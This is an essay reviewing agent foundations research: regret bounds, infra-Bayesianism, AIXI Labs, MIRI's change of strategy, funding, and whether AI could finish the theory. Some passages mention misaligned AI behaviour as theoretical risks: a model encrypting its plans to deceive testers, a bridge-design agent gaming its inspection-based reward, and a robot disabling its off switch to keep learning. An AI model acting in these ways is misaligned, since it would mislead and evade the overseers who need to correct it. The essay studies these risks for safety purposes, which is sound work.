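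Readers debated the same question in the comments on Sperber's *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026). One commenter argued that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Another replied that many kinds of mind are possible, and that current systems give evidence about which kind developers will build. The first commenter answered that an AI might itself invent a new kind. Experiments are therefore most useful if AI systems change slowly enough for developers to notice when a trend stops holding.

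### Proofs and their assumptions

Cryptographers can rarely prove that a code is unbreakable, so they usually prove that anyone who could break it could also solve another problem, such as factoring large numbers, that they assume is hard. A bank that uses the code then has to worry about whether that assumption is true and about how its staff use the code. Kosoy hopes for similar proofs about alignment, and thinks even precise conjectures with strong support would be a large improvement on a chain of informal arguments.

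Kosoy also accepts that a proof isn't enough on its own. A secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, and checking the assumptions behind an AI design may require knowledge of physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

One weakness of the comparison with cryptography is that assumptions about people and their surroundings are much harder to test. The assumption that factoring is hard is short and public, and anyone can try to refute it. In the workshop, the delegation theorem falsely assumed that the caretaker never enters a trap. The theorem would still have helped the developers by stating an assumption they could check, for example by asking a chemist whether the caretaker's habits were safe.

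The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the robot's hypotheses. This is always false for a robot in the real world, so checking the assumption doesn't help. Researchers need theorems with weaker assumptions, which infra-Bayesianism aims to provide. Until they have them, a proof could make developers too confident.

### Aspects of agency that nobody understands

The third claim is the most ambitious, because it makes every basic question about agency relevant to safety. It rests on Kosoy's argument that an AI that lacks some important aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity, while one that has it for reasons nobody understands will probably be misaligned, because alignment is a small target.

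The first half of this argument assumes that people need an AI to protect them, but a treaty might do so instead. Sperber imagines one that freezes development and permits a stronger model only when developers are sure that it is aligned. Sperber suspects that guaranteeing the alignment of one model is much easier than solving alignment for all possible models. A commenter replied that nobody can guarantee even one model's alignment, because a model could encrypt its plans and no test of its behaviour can rule out deception.

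In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth (2026) gives a related reason to doubt that developers must understand agents in general. Programmers can write programs they know how to verify, even though nobody can verify every possible program. Developers might similarly design one predictable agent. A commenter replied that developers would still have to understand minds somewhat more generally, but did not know how much more.

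The claim about a small target also doesn't distinguish harmful gaps in understanding from harmless ones. Better search made the bridge designer dangerous because its reward depended on passing inspection. If the reward had depended on the bridge still standing after 50 years, the same improvement would have made its bridges safer. The argument is therefore strongest for aspects of agency that affect what an AI pursues, or that help it exploit mistakes in its goal.

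### Would the theory describe trained networks?

A regret bound limits how badly an agent performs, regardless of how it works internally. Suppose a repair robot's score falls sharply if it disables its off switch. If a theorem guarantees a nearly perfect score, the robot must leave the switch alone, and the developers don't need a separate theory to explain why it does.

Some researchers think this argument is too simple. A learner that only adjusts the weights of a list of hypotheses has no aims of its own, but a system that invents new concepts may have to choose what to think about and learn which thoughts are useful. It could then develop its own aims and, for example, disable its off switch because staying on lets it learn more. If trained networks work like this, they may not satisfy the regret bound, and any proof that they do would have to explain why such aims never develop.

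Kosoy argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep learning, must have regret that shrinks on average over some natural prior. Nobody yet knows what that prior is for deep learning, so developers can't use the claim to predict what a particular network will do. The usefulness of a regret bound also depends on its assumptions. Matolcsi's agent, for example, could have low regret and still touch the hot stove.

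Another of Sperber's readers, who had given a talk on the field, complained that the field had not caught up with deep learning. If these theories apply to every agent, researchers should be able to test whether Gemini updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian, or whether Claude's weights contain natural abstractions. The reader had found little work of this kind beyond papers in which researchers ask models how they would act in cases like Newcomb's problem.

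AIXI Labs, which announced its launch in July 2026, wants to close this gap. Its researchers plan to study risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI, then test the most promising ideas on agents built from large language models. They do not require efficient algorithms with worst-case guarantees, because AI has succeeded by learning shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case. They believe that reinforcement learning agents with long-term goals become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but say this claim needs to be stated more rigorously.

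A commenter on the announcement saw little reason to believe it. AIXI treats reward as the thing to maximise, whereas developers use it to signal the behaviour they want. They favour methods for which this signal works, such as training on short tasks that are easy to judge. As long as they do, their systems may not come to resemble AIXI.

### Neither mathematics nor science

Agent foundations researchers rarely run experiments, and outsiders often ask why. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, replies that the field is not really mathematics or science. Altair wants to understand agents in the real world, while mathematicians may study any consistent set of axioms. Altair also thinks people already have enough observations of agents but do not yet understand them, so the field does not need to collect more as a science would. Researchers also cannot experiment on powerful agents, because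 none exist and building one would be too dangerous.

Altair compares the field to the theory of computation. Alan Turing was trying to understand computation in his 1936 paper, and Altair doubts that experiments played any part in it. Altair also points out that physicists got the first nuclear reactions mostly right on the first try.

An anonymous commenter on the essay argued that most mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people remember the exceptions. Computation has a simple, exact definition, but many other intuitive ideas do not, and agency may be one of them. The commenter also suggested that researchers could test their theories on people, or on current AI models, which are cheap to study. If a theory has no implications for either, there is little reason to trust what it implies about the first powerful AI.

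Another reader listed successes of abstract reasoning, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity and Einstein's thought experiments, and added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The commenter replied that abstract reasoning succeeded in those cases because scientists tested the theories it produced and discarded the ones that failed.

Counterexamples give the field one reliable check on its conjectures. The password game refuted a natural regret bound, and an agent with a lamp refuted Kosoy's first conjecture about inferring goals. But such counterexamples cannot show whether a definition of "agent" or "aligned" fits real systems. Researchers can test this only where the theory has observable consequences. For example, they could estimate a trained agent's world model from its choices, as the theorem about general agents allows, and check whether the model predicts what the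 agent does next.

Sperber argues that agent foundations relies on hidden assumptions. The essay compares the field to the work of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who expressed his ideas in graphs and algebraic symbols. Sperber thinks the notation made these ideas look sophisticated, although theories built on other theories could predict little. Sperber suggests stating assumptions as explicit axioms. Some readers found the criticism inconsistent, because it accuses the field of both too little rigour and too much formalism, and they wanted more examples. The criticism does apply to some of the work, such as the argument about haggling agents, which has not yet produced a rigorous conjecture. The regret bounds for robust bandits, however, come with a full list of assumptions.

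### How confused is everyone?

Wyeth is about 65% confident that "we are confused about agency" is the wrong description of the situation, although people in the field often say it when they argue for delaying AI until the mathematics is ready. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents. Wyeth compares agency to life, which has some common principles, such as evolution, and many different mechanisms. On this view, researchers should choose specific puzzles that matter for safety, such as how people could read what an AI has learned, or what it means for a system to accept correction reliably. But Wyeth thinks Kosoy and Appel should continue their broader study of agency because they are very good at it.

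One commenter objected that the flaws in expected utility theory are clues to a better theory. Physicists before Einstein also had many useful equations about space and time, but they were still confused about both. Wyeth sees no reason to expect a single elegant theory of agents with limited computation, and compares AI safety to landing on the moon, which people achieved by overcoming one obstacle after another. Another reply was that AI safety has only reached the stage of the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903.

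The results on robust bandits give Wyeth some support. An efficient learner exists when the options form a ball, but none exists when they form a cube unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. We would expect sharp limits like this if no tidy general theory exists, but they could also mean that nobody has found the right class of hypotheses yet.

### People, money and time

MIRI did much of the early research, but its leaders no longer expect the theory to be ready in time. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) summarised a new strategy in which MIRI's top priority was policy change and public communication. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce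 significant results soon enough. In a December update, MIRI (2024) added that alignment research across the field had moved far too slowly to prevent disaster.

MIRI changed its strategy because it thought time was too short, so the change is evidence about how fast the research goes, but not much evidence about whether alignment needs it. In 2023, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the learning-theoretic agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time.

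The groups still at work are small. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) consists of Kosoy and Appel. Kosoy says the $400,000 it spent in a year came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and MIRI. AIXI Labs is a London non-profit whose core team is Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. It has grants from a fund called AISTOF and from the Alignment Project, a programme of the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute also wants researchers to study agents that run programs and learn from the results, and knows of no earlier work on proving bounds for them.

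For comparison, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from a fundraiser, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The total would fund CORAL for about 40 years. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research, but most of its work is now on communication and policy.

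More money might do little to speed up the theory. Soares has argued that adding researchers to an existing alignment programme doesn't help much. Kosoy disagrees, at least about the learning-theoretic agenda, which has many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. CORAL's failure to raise money for a third researcher has made this harder to test.

Short timelines also affect what individual researchers choose to work on. Wyeth has become more convinced that superintelligence may arrive soon, partly because Wyeth's earlier expectations about the limits of language models held up poorly. Wyeth is now moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations to more direct safety research.

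In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that even a hopelessly incomplete theory could be useful, because people could give it to future AIs to finish. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. The commenter Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines still make such work perhaps ten times less useful, and that researchers could spend the same hours testing current systems or working on policy.

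Even if theory is worth only a tenth as much on short timelines, it could still be the better choice. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing how much work would achieve on each timeline by how likely that timeline is. Suppose there is a 70% chance of short timelines, and an hour of testing is worth 1 on any timeline. If an hour of theory is worth 5 on long timelines and 0.5 on short ones, its average value is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5, or 1.85, so theory is the better choice. If it is worth only 2 and 0.2, the average is 0.74, and testing is better. Nobody has reliable estimates of the real values.

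### Could AI do the research?

Nesov's argument depends on future AI systems being able to finish the theory. GPT-6 Astra has already contributed to the learning theory of agents by finding the improvement that reduced the regret of Kosoy and Pathak's efficient bandit algorithm to order √T. But Kosoy and Pathak had defined the problem, chosen the measure of success and proved a weaker result, so the model had a precise target.

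Much of agent foundations has no settled formal statement to prove, because the hard part is choosing the definition. For example, a proof checker could confirm that an agent is asymptotically optimal in Lattimore and Hutter's sense, but the check would not reveal that an agent stuck forever at reward 0 also meets this standard.

Nesov argues that the judgement of today's researchers is useful because it lets them write prompts that steer future AIs towards turning an early theory into practical techniques. If those AIs prove theorems well but judge definitions badly, a few small groups of people will still have to do the slowest part of the work.

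AI might help researchers test their definitions of a safe agent. Given a proposed definition, a model could search for an agent that satisfies it but still causes obvious harm, such as burning down a workshop. A computer could check that the agent meets the definition, and a person could see that the result was bad without special expertise.
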